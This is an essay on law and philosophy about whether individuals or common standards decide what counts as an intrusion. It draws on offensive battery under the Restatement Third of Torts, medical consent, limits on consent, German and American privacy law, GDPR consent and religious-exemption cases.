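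The medical analogy is weaker than it looks, because refusing a transfusion keeps something out of the patient's own body and leaves the doctor free to treat other people, while an employee who objects to all touch makes a claim on how everyone in the office moves around. The case for letting each agent set the standard therefore depends mainly on the argument about legitimate interests. That argument is persuasive for Bella, who loses nothing by leaving the butterfly alone. It is less persuasive for the caterer, who had a meal to serve, although he could have warned Omar in a sentence.

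Part (b) was narrower than the plain own-standard rule. "Knows" meant that the actor was aware, at the time, that the other person would almost certainly be highly offended. Neither carelessly failing to notice nor knowing that the contact would offend a little was enough. A hand on the arm crosses Mira's threshold, but it might well bother her without highly offending her. The reporters set the bar this high partly to discourage fraudulent claims.

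A judge could also refuse to impose liability if it would violate public policy or if avoiding the contact would be unduly burdensome. A patient could not insist on nurses of a particular race, and an employee could not object only to handshakes from gay or Hispanic colleagues. The burden did not have to be heavy to override the protected party's own standard. Modest staffing difficulties would excuse a hospital from providing an all-female team, even if it was the only hospital in the area. An employer would not have to make people wear gloves because a colleague with obsessive-compulsive disorder couldn't bear papers they had touched.

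Within those limits, however, Mira did not need a good reason. Under the reasonable-dignity test, courts have given no weight to mistaken fears of illness like hers. When patients in Delaware sued a dentist with HIV, the court held that any fear of AIDS without actual exposure to the virus was unreasonable. But part (b) did not require a sensitivity to rest on true beliefs. A colleague who knew how strongly Mira felt could have been liable for hugging her, unless a judge thought liability would be against public policy.

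One objection to part (b) was that it was unnecessary, because a jury could find Rachel's or Omar's sense of dignity reasonable in light of their religion. The reporters replied with a case in which Omar refuses pork because a relative recently choked to death on it. If that is reasonable too, they argued, then the "reasonable person" standard is just Omar's own standard, and it would be more honest to have a rule about what the actor knew.

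The case law could not settle the argument, because very few plaintiffs had both suffered great offence from a harmless contact and been able to show that the defendant knew they would. The reporters found one decision that clearly went against their rule, about cigar smoke, and a Texas jury instruction that went further than the rule by covering people who only should have known. Several courts that ruled against sensitive plaintiffs noted that the defendant did not know of the sensitivity. In Kansas, for example, a man sued over a supervisor who had tapped him with a rolled-up sheet of paper and put his hands on the man's back, and the court noted that the man had never asked him to stop. These remarks suggest that judges think knowledge matters, but none of the courts held that it was enough for liability.

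### From knowledge to purpose

In 2015 the members endorsed part (b) after what the draft calls "a very close vote". Opponents disliked the lack of judicial support and feared that the rule would make too many people liable. Many of them preferred to require that the actor made the contact in order to offend. Bella might still be liable under that requirement, but Daniel and the caterer would not.

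The law professor Ronald Rotunda raised the dispute in the *Wall Street Journal*. According to the ABA Journal's *Should tapping veiled woman on the shoulder be actionable?*, he objected that a man who taps a veiled Muslim woman on the shoulder to ask for directions would be committing battery. He agreed that offending people is wrong but did not think courts should handle impoliteness. *Influential Legal Group Wants to Change the Law to Accommodate the Thin-Skinned* (Kloster and Blakely, 2015) repeats the example and adds a germophobe who sues over a handshake.

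The veiled woman does not appear in section 103, and the rule would seldom have helped her. A stranger who taps her to ask for directions is liable only if he actually knows that she will find the tap highly offensive, and most men would not know that from her veil alone. The germophobe is a fairer example, because the draft did make coworkers liable for knowingly ignoring a colleague's serious objection to all touch, if respecting it would not interfere with their work. Whether that is absurd depends on how much one thinks people lose by not shaking hands with a colleague who objects.

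Rotunda also complained about the cigar case, in which a North Carolina court in 1979 dismissed a claim against a supervisor who smoked in his own office although he knew that the smoke distressed an employee in the room. The reporters thought the employee would very likely win today. But they reasoned that people now find such smoke offensive, so he could win under the reasonable-dignity test without a special rule for sensitive people. A common standard can also become stricter, and the smoker has no more say over that than over one person's threshold.

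In the version of the section that The ALI Adviser published in May 2017, either knowledge or a purpose to offend was enough for liability. According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, a motion to strike the knowledge provision passed at that year's annual meeting, and the reporters agreed to insert "sole or principal" before "purpose". The section came back to the members because the vote was close.

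The members approved a revised section, now numbered 3, in 2019. *Justifying and Categorizing Tort Doctrines* (Simons, 2022) quotes the new wording, which requires the actor to know that the contact is highly offensive to the other person's sense of dignity and also to act "with the primary purpose that the contact will be highly offensive". Under this wording, knowledge alone is no longer enough for this kind of liability. The members completed the project in 2021, and the volume came out in April 2026. The American Law Institute's *Intentional Torts to Persons Is Now Available* (2026) mentions no further change to the section.

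Kenneth Simons, who was chief reporter, says that the members, like the reporters, wanted liability for the caterer and for someone who kisses a partner knowing that she objects to kissing before an engagement. The members were more comfortable reaching that result through a flexible standard of reasonableness. Simons says that one could see this as hiding the problem inside an opaque standard or as sensible caution about expanding liability, and that over time the flexible test may become something like the rule the reporters wanted.

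Under the compromise, Donna has a claim against a prankster who sets out to upset her, but not against a coworker who knows about her phobia and doesn't bother to keep his butterflies away from her. Daniel was closer to the coworker, since he thought Rachel's preference foolish and didn't want to hurt her. People like Rachel must now persuade a jury that their sensitivity is reasonable. A jury will probably accept a well-known religious rule but may not accept the grief of the man whose relative choked, though both guests told the caterer the same thing. This is a real drawback of leaving extension to a common standard. Doing so also fits poorly with the rest of the project, because the intentional torts mostly reject the loose reasonableness tests of negligence law, as Simons and Cardi (2018) point out in *Restating the Intentional Torts to Persons*.

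### Three ways to read a person's will

Even if only Joan's will counts in deciding whether she consented, somebody has to decide what her will is. Courts used to cover many situations with the phrase "implied consent". Simons thinks the phrase is close to empty, because courts could apply it whenever they felt that a plaintiff should lose. The new Restatement replaces it with several narrower categories.

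Actual consent is a person's willingness for the contact to happen, whether or not she communicates it. A colleague who puts an arm around Joan commits no battery if she welcomes it, even if the colleague doesn't know that she does. This rule fits the view of philosophers who think consent is a state of mind. Consent covers only the kind of contact the person had in mind, so agreeing to a handshake is not agreeing to a crushing one. She can also attach conditions to her consent or withdraw it, and consent obtained by fraud or duress may not count.

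Apparent consent depends on what the actor reasonably believed. In Simons's example, a woman hugs her old roommate at a college reunion. The roommate hates it but had given no sign of objecting. The woman isn't liable, because most people in her place would have thought the hug was welcome. A reasonable observer's reading of the roommate therefore overrides what she actually wanted. That seems acceptable for a single hug, since the alternative is to hold people liable for mistakes they could not have avoided.

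Presumed consent applies where a community's social norms justify going ahead without asking and the actor has no reason to think that this particular person would refuse. For example, a high school basketball player pats a teammate on the buttocks after a good shot, as is customary on their team. Consent is the default here, but the teammate can opt out by telling the other players that he doesn't like it. Any reason to expect a refusal is enough to displace the default, which is a lower bar than the 2015 draft set for a known sensitivity.

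Simons insists on both conditions. If actors could rely only on their own assumption that someone would have agreed, they would never need to ask, and the rights that battery protects would "drastically shrink". The hairdresser who correctly guessed his sleeping customer's taste would not be liable. A separate rule covers emergency treatment of an unconscious patient.

Silence is harder to interpret when the contact is sexual. The Restatement accepts that "no means no" but takes no position on whether "only yes means yes", because the drafters thought current norms were clear only on the first. Simons concedes that the Restatement doesn't explore which social norms should matter or why. A norm that most people follow may still be unfair to the person whose silence it is used to interpret.

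All three categories matter only when the contact would otherwise be a battery. The basketball player gains legal protection by objecting, because an unwanted pat on the buttocks offends a reasonable sense of dignity. Mira gains none by objecting to a tap on the shoulder, and a bus passenger can't forbid others to brush against him as they board. The Restatement excuses minor contacts that are clearly justified in a crowded world, even when someone objects.

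### What a patient needs to know

Self-determination has the most scope in medicine. In *Schloendorff v. Society of New York Hospital* (1914), Mary Schloendorff said she had agreed to an examination under ether but had told the doctors not to operate. A surgeon removed a tumour while she was unconscious, and she then developed gangrene and lost several fingers. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that every adult of sound mind has a right "to determine what shall be done with his own body". Schloendorff still lost her case, because the court held that a charitable hospital was not responsible for its doctors' wrongs.

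A right to refuse an operation is of limited use to a patient who doesn't know what it might do to her. Courts came to treat a failure to disclose risks mainly as negligence, provided the patient had agreed to the basic procedure, and they then had to decide which risks a doctor must mention. British courts long left this largely to the medical profession, so a doctor usually wasn't liable if a responsible body of doctors would also have kept quiet about the risk. In effect, doctors as a group set the standard for their own conduct. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), an American federal court moved to a common standard based on what a reasonable person in the patient's position would want to know.

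The UK Supreme Court went further in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery was a small woman with diabetes, which tends to produce large babies. In such pregnancies there was a 9 to 10 per cent chance that the baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Montgomery told her obstetrician that she was worried about the baby's size. The obstetrician did not mention the risk, because serious injury to the baby was unlikely and she thought most women would respond by asking for a Caesarean, which she didn't think was in their interests. The baby's shoulders got stuck for twelve minutes, and he suffered severe brain damage.

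The court held that a doctor must take reasonable care to tell the patient about material risks. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. This test has the same two parts as section 103, with a common standard for everyone and an individual one for people whose concerns the actor can discover. The individual part is stronger than the one the American Law Institute rejected, because the doctor need not know of the patient's concern and the patient need only find the risk significant. For example, a one-in-a-thousand risk to the voice might not matter to most patients but would matter to a professional singer, so a doctor who knows that the patient is one must mention it.

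The stronger rule is workable partly because it requires little of the doctor. Telling the singer about her voice takes a minute and restricts nobody else, whereas rearranging a surgical team restricts several people. The rule has limits, though. A doctor may withhold information that would seriously damage the patient's health. In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the same court held that doctors decide by professional standards which treatments are reasonable alternatives. Patients still decide what matters to them about those treatments.

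### Consent the law won't accept

Joan can agree to a hug, and a patient can agree to abdominal surgery, but English criminal law limits the harm a person can consent to. *R v Brown* (1993) concerned a group of men who had beaten, cut and branded one another in private during sadomasochistic sex over about ten years. Everyone involved had consented, nobody had complained and nobody had needed medical treatment. The House of Lords upheld the convictions by three votes to two. It held that consent is no defence to causing actual bodily harm, which includes fairly minor injuries, unless the activity falls under a recognised exception such as surgery, tattooing or boxing.

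Lord Templeman thought society had to protect itself against "a cult of violence". He and others in the majority also worried about infection, the corruption of young men and the violence escalating. Lord Mustill, dissenting, thought the court was using a law against violence to regulate private sexual behaviour. He would have asked whether the public interest required making these acts criminal, instead of starting from a ban and looking for an exception.

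The exceptions are the weak point in the majority's position. The law lets a boxer try to knock his opponent unconscious in front of a paying crowd. Three years after *Brown*, the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction of a husband who had burned his initials into his wife's buttocks with a hot knife at her request, comparing the branding to tattooing. No difference in harm or consent readily explains why he went free and the men in *Brown* did not. But the European Court of Human Rights found no violation of the men's right to private life, and in 2021 Parliament wrote into statute that consent to serious harm for sexual gratification is no defence.

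Supporters of that statute were thinking of a different situation, where a woman is dead or badly hurt and the man says she consented. Courts can't easily test such a claim, and a rule that makes it irrelevant protects people who never consented. This is a good reason to distrust disputed or unprovable waivers, but it does much less to justify *Brown*, where nobody disputed the waivers.

French authorities overruled one man's consent in the name of dignity. Manuel Wackenheim, a man with dwarfism, earned his living by letting nightclub customers throw him onto an airbed while he wore protective clothing. A mayor banned the show in 1991, and France's highest administrative court upheld the ban in 1995. The court held that respect for human dignity is part of public order, and that it made no difference that Wackenheim took part freely. He complained to the UN Human Rights Committee that the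 ban was an affront to his dignity. He argued that dignity lies in having a job, and that there was little other work for him.

He lost there too, in *Wackenheim v France* (2002). The committee considered whether the ban discriminated against people with dwarfism, and decided that France had an objective and reasonable basis for treating them differently because they were the only people who could be thrown in this way. It did not decide, as people often suppose, that nobody can ever waive his own dignity.

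Dignity is also the test in offensive battery, but there it rarely works against the person it protects. The institute's reporters saw no need to make plaintiffs prove that they personally took offence, because someone who didn't mind a contact that would offend most people is unlikely to sue. That safeguard depends on leaving the decision to sue with the victim. Even when the contact is a crime, the new Restatement ordinarily bars a person who consented to it from recovering damages. In *Brown* and *Wackenheim* the state prosecuted or imposed the ban, so the men's lack of complaint could not protect them.

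A defender of the French ban can still argue that the shows affected other people. If they encouraged crowds to treat everyone with dwarfism as an object to throw, Wackenheim's consent could not settle whether they should go on, because he could waive only his own protection. But that argument depends on evidence of what the shows did to other people, not on a claim that Wackenheim had misjudged his own dignity.

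## Who decides what counts as an invasion of privacy?

A colleague can also intrude on Mira without touching her, by telling the whole office about the illness she fears. This crosses a boundary around what other people know about her. One of the founding ideas of privacy law is that each person controls that boundary. In 1967 the American political scientist Alan Westin defined privacy as the claim of individuals, groups and institutions to decide "when, how, and to what extent" others learn about them.

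Austin (2019), in *Re-reading Westin*, says this sentence deeply influenced data protection law but is only the start of Westin's definition. Westin went on to describe privacy as a voluntary and temporary withdrawal from society into solitude, a small group of intimates, the anonymity of a crowd, or reserve, which means keeping things to yourself while others tactfully let you. People can have too much privacy as well as too little. Someone who has fallen into a crevice is out of everyone's sight, but few would say she is enjoying her privacy. Westin thought that each person keeps adjusting the balance, wanting solitude at one moment and a friend at the next. An outsider could hardly keep track of these changes, which is a good reason to let the person choose.

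Westin called privacy a claim, though, and his definition specifies who makes the claim but not who decides whether to accept it. In *Social and Political Dimensions of Privacy* (2003), he wrote that a society treats conduct it accepts, such as a religious belief or a sexual orientation, as a private matter, and allows no claim of privacy for conduct it doesn't accept. A gay civil servant in 1950s Washington could decide for himself that his employer shouldn't know about his sexuality, but the employer felt free to find out and dismiss him.

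### The German census

West Germany planned a census for 1983. Everyone had to answer questions on topics such as their work, religion, rent and heating, or face a fine. Officials could use the answers to correct the civil registers and pass individual records, without names, to ministries and local councils. Several citizens complained to the Federal Constitutional Court.

In its *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983*, the court held that the constitution's protection of dignity and personality includes a right to "informational self-determination", which means that individuals may, in principle, decide for themselves whether to disclose their personal data and how it may be used.

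The court argued that computers threatened people's freedom to act, because they could store facts about a person indefinitely, retrieve them within seconds and combine them into a nearly complete profile. People who can't tell what others know about them can't plan with confidence, and those who fear a permanent record of unusual behaviour will avoid behaving unusually. If you expect the authorities to note who attends a demonstration, you may stay at home, even though nobody has forbidden you to go. The court thought this would damage democracy as well as the individual, since democracy depends on citizens who take part.

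On this reasoning, a fact doesn't have to be intimate to need protection. The court said that automatic processing leaves no data insignificant, because its significance depends on how someone might use it and what they might link it to. Your route to work reveals little in a table of traffic statistics, but much more when someone compares it with a list of clinics. A common standard that protected only a fixed list of sensitive subjects would leave such facts unprotected.

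Yet the court denied that anyone has "absolute or unlimited control" over their data. It said personal information reflects social reality, so it doesn't belong exclusively to the person it describes. If Joan shared an office with Tom for ten years, for example, that is a fact about Tom too. The legislature may therefore restrict the right for an overriding public interest, as long as the statute is clear, goes no further than necessary and includes safeguards against abuse.

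The court applied these conditions to the census and upheld the questions, subject to better safeguards. A citizen therefore had to answer the question about her heating even if she found it intrusive. The court struck down the rules on correcting the registers and on passing records to ministries and councils, but let researchers have data without names and addresses.

She gained a right to a justification. She didn't have to explain why she minded, or show that a reasonable person would mind. Demanding the information interfered with her self-determination whatever her reasons, and the state had to show that it had a good enough reason to do so. The own-standard rule also allows an act to intrude on people without wronging them, as when a firefighter breaks down a family's door.

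How well such a right protects people depends on how strictly judges enforce it against the state. *A Pantomime of Privacy* (Miller, 2017) examines the same court's 2016 ruling on the anti-terrorism powers of the federal police. The judges left most of the powers in place and asked for detailed corrections, many about safeguards such as record-keeping and deletion deadlines. Miller thinks this is typical of German privacy law and falls well short of a right to be let alone.

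### The diary case

The court came closer to absolute protection in a murder case, over which it split evenly. A man stood trial for killing a woman in August 1985, which he denied. On a psychologist's advice, he had earlier written private notes about his failure to find a partner. In them he said he would very likely commit a sex crime without therapy, and described spending half an hour fighting the urge. Investigators found the notes in his room at his parents' house. The trial court heard three of them through an expert witness, over the defence's objection, and relied partly on them to convict him.

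The *Order of the Second Senate of 14 September 1989* sets out how to decide whether a court may use such notes:

1. People may in principle decide whether to disclose aspects of their personal life, but public interests can limit this.
2. Within private life there is an inviolable core. The state may not enter it for any reason, however weighty, so judges don't balance interests there.
3. If the person doesn't care about keeping a matter secret, it generally falls outside the core.
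4. A wish for secrecy is not enough to place a matter inside the core. The content must also be highly personal, and judges must consider how, and how strongly, it affects other people or the community. A diary entry that plans a crime is outside.
5. Outside the core, the state still needs an overriding public interest, and judges must weigh it against the person's rights in each case.

Four of the eight justices thought the trial court could use the notes. They said that by writing his thoughts down, the man had let them out of the one place he alone controlled and had taken the risk that others would read them. The notes also helped to explain the killing and suggested that he was dangerous, so they concerned the public. A court can't punish someone fairly without understanding his personality, and the four didn't think a suspect was entitled to block that inquiry, even where the inquiry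 could only help him. They placed the notes outside the core and found that the interest in solving a murder outweighed his interest in secrecy.

The other four thought the notes belonged to the core. The way the man kept them showed he meant them to stay secret. They were an inner monologue, and writing it down had not changed that. He had written them eight months or more before the killing, and they contained nothing about it. The link to the crime appeared only in hindsight, so he could not have foreseen or controlled it. These justices also warned that almost any insight into a suspect's mind might bear on his guilt, so suspicion alone would be enough to abolish the core. They would have excluded the notes even as evidence in his favour, just as a suspect may stay silent even when speaking would help him.

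The man lost because the court could not find a violation on a tied vote. The four judges who prevailed had a strong case for reading the notes, but a weaker one for denying that they were part of the core. They used the public interest twice, first to move the notes outside the core and then to justify reading them. Their point about writing is also too broad, because it would apply to every diary, and the court accepted in the same order that some diaries deserve absolute protection.

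For the core of private life, then, German law allows waiver but not extension. A person's indifference can take a matter out of the core, while the strongest wish can't put one in. Translated into the notation of the own-standard rule, an act intrudes on the core only if it passes both thresholds:

m(a, p) > max( t<sub>p</sub>, t<sub>common</sub> )

Waiver has limits. The man had agreed to let investigators take the notes and had discussed them with the expert, but the criminal appeal court presumed that he still wanted them kept secret. Like the patient who lets a surgeon remove a tumour but not her appendix, he had consented to one thing, not to everything that might follow from it. Extension still has some effect, because the state must weigh a person's wish to keep something outside the core secret, though it need not obey that wish.

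### What society is prepared to accept

American judges arrived at a similar combination in a different way. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government, so courts must first decide what counts as a search. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), FBI agents attached a listening device to the outside of a public telephone booth to record a man discussing bets. The Supreme Court held that this was a search, even though nothing had entered the booth.

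Justice John Harlan's separate opinion supplied the test that later courts adopted. A person must have shown an actual expectation of privacy, and society must be prepared to recognise that expectation as reasonable. In Harlan's examples, someone who leaves an object in plain view fails the first condition because he hasn't shown any intention of keeping it to himself. Someone who talks in the open fails the second because, even if he hopes nobody is listening, it would be unreasonable to expect privacy there. Again, the individual can waive protection but can't extend it beyond what society accepts as reasonable.

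People can wish for privacy without expecting it, so a standard based on expectation can favour the actor. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court imagined the government announcing on television that it would now enter homes without warrants, after which nobody would expect privacy at home. The court said that judges should then ask what people are entitled to expect. Otherwise the government could remove people's claim to privacy just by announcing that it would intrude, much as the trumpeter could keep playing until his neighbour stopped expecting quiet.

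Kerr (2014), in *Katz Has Only One Step*, argues that the requirement that a person actually expected privacy has no effect in practice and should be abolished. He examined cases from 2012 and found that most opinions applying the test never mentioned the requirement. Those that mentioned it usually didn't apply it, and where judges did apply it, it made no difference to the result. Kerr attributes this to a misunderstanding. He thinks Harlan wanted to restate older cases in which people gave up protection by inviting others to look, but later judges treated such cases as questions of reasonableness.

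If Kerr is right, American search law has only a common standard, and it isn't clear how judges know what society accepts. Researchers have surveyed the public about which police methods it finds intrusive, but Scott-Hayward and Fradella (2025) found that few courts use empirical research to support their opinions on privacy. In practice, judges often rely on their own beliefs about what society accepts, so the standard is closer to one set by the neutral judge in the trumpet dispute than to one set by the building's residents.

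Ignoring the individual's own view also affects waiver, because judges who don't ask what a person meant to give up can decide that he gave up privacy without meaning to. The caller in *Smith* lost because he had conveyed the numbers he dialled to the telephone company. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), police investigating the robbery of a credit union in Virginia had made Google hand over location records for phones nearby around that time. The records covered 19 users at first, and police narrowed these to three names, including Okello Chatrie's. The government tried the same argument as in *Smith*, saying that Chatrie had lost any expectation of privacy by turning on Google's Location History service.

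Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five of the nine justices, rejected this. Google had repeatedly prompted users to turn the service on, and told those with Android phones that their devices wouldn't "work correctly" without it. The prompt didn't disclose how often or how precisely Google would record their movements, or that police might obtain the records. Kagan wrote that people don't give up their privacy by doing what phone users ordinarily do. The court did not decide whether the police's warrant had made the search reasonable.

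This limit on waiver is sensible, but it depends on what phone users in general do and understand, so Kagan didn't need to find out what Chatrie himself had thought. Someone who had read all the small print and didn't mind it would probably get the same protection.

American law does not depend on anyone's threshold for physical intrusions by the police. Kerr (2025), in *The Two Tests of Search Law*, describes police surveillance of a gambling den in Washington in 1958. Police in the empty house next door pushed a microphone on a metal rod into the shared wall. Its tip went between an eighth and five-sixteenths of an inch past the midpoint and touched a heating duct, which carried sound from the whole house. Lower courts thought the crossing too slight to matter, but the Supreme Court disagreed in 1961. On Kerr's reading, any unpermitted physical entry into a protected space still counts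 as a search, however small.

The threshold for intrusion can be lower when fewer consequences follow from calling something an intrusion. A threshold of zero, under which even the slightest effect counts, would be unworkable among neighbours, whose breath and noise reach one another all day. It works for police searches because the police may still carry out a search if they can justify it, usually by getting a warrant first.

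### Consent under the GDPR

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR, has applied since 2018 and covers companies as well as public bodies. Anyone who uses personal data needs one of six legal grounds, which include the consent of the person the data is about. Consent is valid only if it is freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous.

- It is freely given only if the person can refuse without suffering for it. Employees can rarely consent freely to what an employer wants, and it counts against a company if it withholds a service from people who won't agree to uses of data that the service doesn't need.
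- It is specific if the person agrees to a stated purpose. A company with several purposes should let people accept some and refuse others.
- It is informed if the person knows at least who wants the data and why.
- It is unambiguous if the person makes a statement or takes some clear action. Silence doesn't count, and neither does a box that the company ticked in advance.

The company must be able to prove that it got consent, and people must be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it. In 2019 the French regulator fined Google 50 million euros, partly because Google had scattered the relevant information across several documents and ticked a box for personalised advertising in advance. These rules make the company bear the risk of misunderstanding. It can't treat silence as consent, whereas battery law excuses a hug if the other person's silence reasonably looked like consent.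 It also can't rely on consent obtained through a screen designed to mislead.

The difference is reasonable because a company that wants data from millions of people has the money and time to ask them, while a request for specific and informed consent would spoil most hugs. The GDPR also limits what consent can do. For example, it lets member states decide that people can't authorise certain uses of their health data.

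The regulation goes further than battery law on extension. A company may use data without consent if it has a "legitimate interest" that the person's own interests don't outweigh. That is a common standard, but people can object to the use afterwards. If the purpose is direct marketing, the company must then stop, and the person need not give a reason. For other purposes, the person must give a reason based on her particular situation, and the company may continue if it shows compelling grounds.

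So Mira can't require her colleagues to avoid all physical contact with her, but she can require a furniture shop to stop sending her its catalogue. Her reasons are no better in the second case, but the shop can take her off its list with almost no effort, and nobody else has to change what they do.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, that would keep the original definition of consent but change how companies ask for it. Websites that want consent to read data on someone's device would have to let the person refuse in one click and, after a refusal, would have to wait six months before asking again for the same purpose. Browsers could also send the person's answer automatically. The proposal would also let companies rely on legitimate interest to develop AI systems with personal data, but people would have an unconditional right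 to object, as they already do for marketing.

The Digital Markets Act, which borrows the GDPR's idea of consent, has already led to a dispute about free choice. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta 200 million euros under the Act. Meta had told Facebook and Instagram users in Europe to accept advertising based on their combined data or pay for a subscription. The Commission held that Meta should also have offered users an equivalent service that used less of their data.

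### Too many choices

The American law professor Daniel Solove doubts that better consent rules can solve the problem. In 2013 he criticised what he calls privacy self-management, which means giving people rights over their data and leaving them to weigh the pros and cons. Most people don't read privacy notices, and those who do often misunderstand them. His more serious objection is that even a well-informed, rational person couldn't manage their privacy this way.

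Part of the difficulty is the number of decisions. Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated in 2008 that an American internet user would need about 200 hours a year to read the privacy policy of every website she visited. The other part is that pieces of data can reveal more together than separately. A shopper may not mind a shop knowing that she bought unscented lotion, or vitamins, or a large handbag. But a retailer that combines these purchases may work out that she is pregnant, which she might mind very much. She couldn't have weighed that risk at the till, because it depended on purchases she hadn't made yet.

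Applying the own-standard rule one act at a time can miss intrusions that build up across many acts. Suppose Mira's threshold for disclosures is 5, and forty companies each learn something about her that scores 1. None of them has intruded on her. If a data broker buys all forty items, it holds at least 40 points' worth of information about her, and more if the items reveal something new in combination. The measure m therefore has to cover what an actor ends up knowing, not only what it learned in each transaction.

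One reply is that Solove's criticism applies to asking people to judge each company separately, on terms the company wrote. Mira could instead set a standard once, such as "no advertising based on my health", and have every company follow it. That would remove most of the 200 hours. Her standard would also cover combined data if it applied to what companies infer about her as well as what they collect.

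Another reply, from Austin, is to change the options people choose from. She compares the present situation to a neighbourhood whose shops sell no fresh fruit or vegetables. Clearer nutrition labels wouldn't help people there, because they have no healthy option to buy. Similarly, consent forms do little good if every available service tracks its users. Austin wants the law to regulate the digital environment as it regulates roads and cars, so that people can choose privacy and get it.

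Together these replies answer much of the criticism, but at a price. Somebody other than Mira has to decide which options companies must offer, and nobody can set a threshold for inferences that no one has thought of yet. A protective default is a better safeguard there than another question. Solove himself doesn't want to abolish consent. He sees a dilemma, because consent as people now give it can excuse almost any use of data, while forbidding uses that people want would be paternalistic. (What people want is itself hard to pin down, since many say they value privacy and then give it up for a small convenience.)

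### The norms of the setting

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which she set out in 2004 and developed in a 2010 book, holds that privacy consists in information flowing in ways that fit the norms of the setting, not in control. A flow is described by who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it passes. Changing any of these can turn a proper flow into a violation. For example, a doctor may tell a specialist about a patient's depression but may not tell the patient's employer.

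The theory explains cases that a single threshold handles badly. Mira's manager may intrude on her by learning one fact, while a hospital may know far more about her without intruding. The theory also spares people most of the choices that worry Solove. Patients don't have to negotiate confidentiality with each new doctor, because everyone already knows the norm.

Under contextual integrity, an alternative to the own-standard rule, the individual doesn't make the final decision. A patient can't stop her doctor from reporting a dangerous infection if the norms of medicine and public health require it. And it isn't proper for a pharmacy to sell her prescription records to an insurer just because she clicked "I agree." Her consent may help make a flow of information appropriate, but it isn't necessarily enough.

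A defender of self-determination can begin by pointing out that following a privacy norm sometimes means following the person's own standard. Nissenbaum includes the consent of the person the information is about among the terms on which it may be shared. When a friend tells you a secret, for example, the norm is that the friend decides who else may know.

More seriously, norms can be unfair to people who differ from the majority. The norms of 1950s Washington gave the gay civil servant no protection, and appealing to them would have confirmed that he had no claim. Nissenbaum's answer is to treat established norms as a starting point and test them against people's interests, wider moral and political values, and the purposes of the setting. That test could well have shown that the dismissals were wrong. But the civil servant would have had to wait for someone to apply it and reach the right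 conclusion.

Powerful actors can also change norms to suit themselves. Austin warns that existing privacy law relies on social norms, which may shift towards disclosure as new uses of information spread. More than 500 million people had turned on Google's Location History by the time of *Chatrie*. If that many people accept constant tracking because their phones repeatedly prompt them to, tracking may come to look like the norm. Google would then have helped set the standard for its own conduct, which is what the own-standard rule is meant to prevent.

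The two approaches fit together best if the norm is the default and the person can depart from it when that burdens others little. Suppose the specialist in a patient's clinic is also her cousin. Medical norms let her doctor discuss the case with him, and the doctor does nothing wrong by doing so before she objects. But if she asks the doctor to consult someone else, and another specialist is available, the usual practice is a poor reason to refuse her. If she asks the doctor not to report her tuberculosis, her own standard can't settle the matter, because the people she might infect have a claim too.

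## What happens when the law takes the claimant's word for it?

Some courts and police forces have gone further than privacy law by accepting what a person says about an intrusion without asking whether a reasonable person would agree. American judges do this when someone says a law burdens their religion, and British police did it for two decades when someone reported an act as hateful.

### An honest conviction

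Eddie Thomas, a Jehovah's Witness, made sheet steel in an Indiana foundry. About a year after he started, the foundry closed and his employer moved him to a department that made turrets for tanks. Every other department also made weapons. He asked the company to lay him off, it refused, and he quit. Indiana then denied him unemployment benefits.

Thomas's position was hard to explain. According to FindLaw's text of the case, he said he could in good conscience make raw steel that others might turn into a tank. A friend at the plant, also a Witness, had told him that working on the turrets was not "unscriptural". Indiana's highest court found his belief unclear and called it a "personal philosophical choice".

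In *Thomas v. Review Board* (1981), the US Supreme Court ruled eight to one for Thomas, a Jehovah's Witness who was willing to make steel but quit his job rather than make tank turrets. The court said judges should not decide whether that distinction was reasonable, or whether Thomas understood his faith better than a fellow Witness who disagreed with him. They should ask only whether he had quit out of an "honest conviction" that his religion forbade the work. The court left room to reject a claim that was bizarre and clearly not religious in motivation.

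Thomas set his own threshold, but Indiana could still have refused him benefits by showing that refusal was the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling interest. The state argued that paying people like Thomas would encourage many others to leave their jobs and lead employers to question applicants about their beliefs. The court found no evidence of either.

A year later, the same argument came before the Supreme Court in the case of Edwin Lee, an Amish employer who refused to pay social security taxes because his faith requires the Amish to look after their own. The government said that paying would not really conflict with Amish belief. The Court declined to judge that and accepted that the tax burdened his religion. It still ruled against him, because the tax system could not work if people could opt out whenever their beliefs conflicted with it.

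When judges accept the believer's word, the government has to rely heavily on its reasons for the law, and in 1990 the Supreme Court decided that this was too much to require. *Employment Division v. Smith* concerned two drug counsellors who had lost their jobs for taking peyote in a Native American Church ceremony. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that judges can't rank beliefs by importance, so a strict test would let any sincere objection threaten almost any law. The majority held that the Constitution generally doesn't require exemptions from neutral laws that apply to everyone. Judges still wouldn't call the line a believer drew unreasonable, but in most cases it no longer won the believer an exemption. In 1993 Congress restored the strict test by statute for laws that "substantially burden" the exercise of religion.

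### Whose burden is substantial?

The meaning of that word, "substantially", was disputed in *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014). Hobby Lobby is a chain of craft shops owned by a Christian family, the Greens. Federal rules required its health plan to cover twenty methods of contraception. The Greens believed that four of them could destroy an embryo, and that paying for insurance that covered those four would make them complicit. The government argued that the connection between paying for the insurance and destroying an embryo was too remote, because an employee would first have to choose to use one of the four.

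Five justices ruled for the Greens. They thought the government was in effect arguing that the Greens' belief was unreasonable, and cited *Thomas* for the rule that courts may not decide whether a belief is reasonable. They did assess the pressure on the company, which faced fines of up to about $475 million a year if it left the four methods out, and found that pressure substantial.

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting, accepted that the Greens were sincere but thought judges should decide whether a burden is substantial. The law professor Frederick Gedicks has since argued that the majority's approach makes religious objectors judges in their own cause. This argument is especially strong when the objection is to complicity. Unlike Thomas, who objected to work he did himself, the Greens objected to their part in what an employee might do. Almost any payment contributes to something the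 payer dislikes. The Greens decided how much of an employee's choice to count as their own act, so they supplied part of the measure, m, as well as the threshold.

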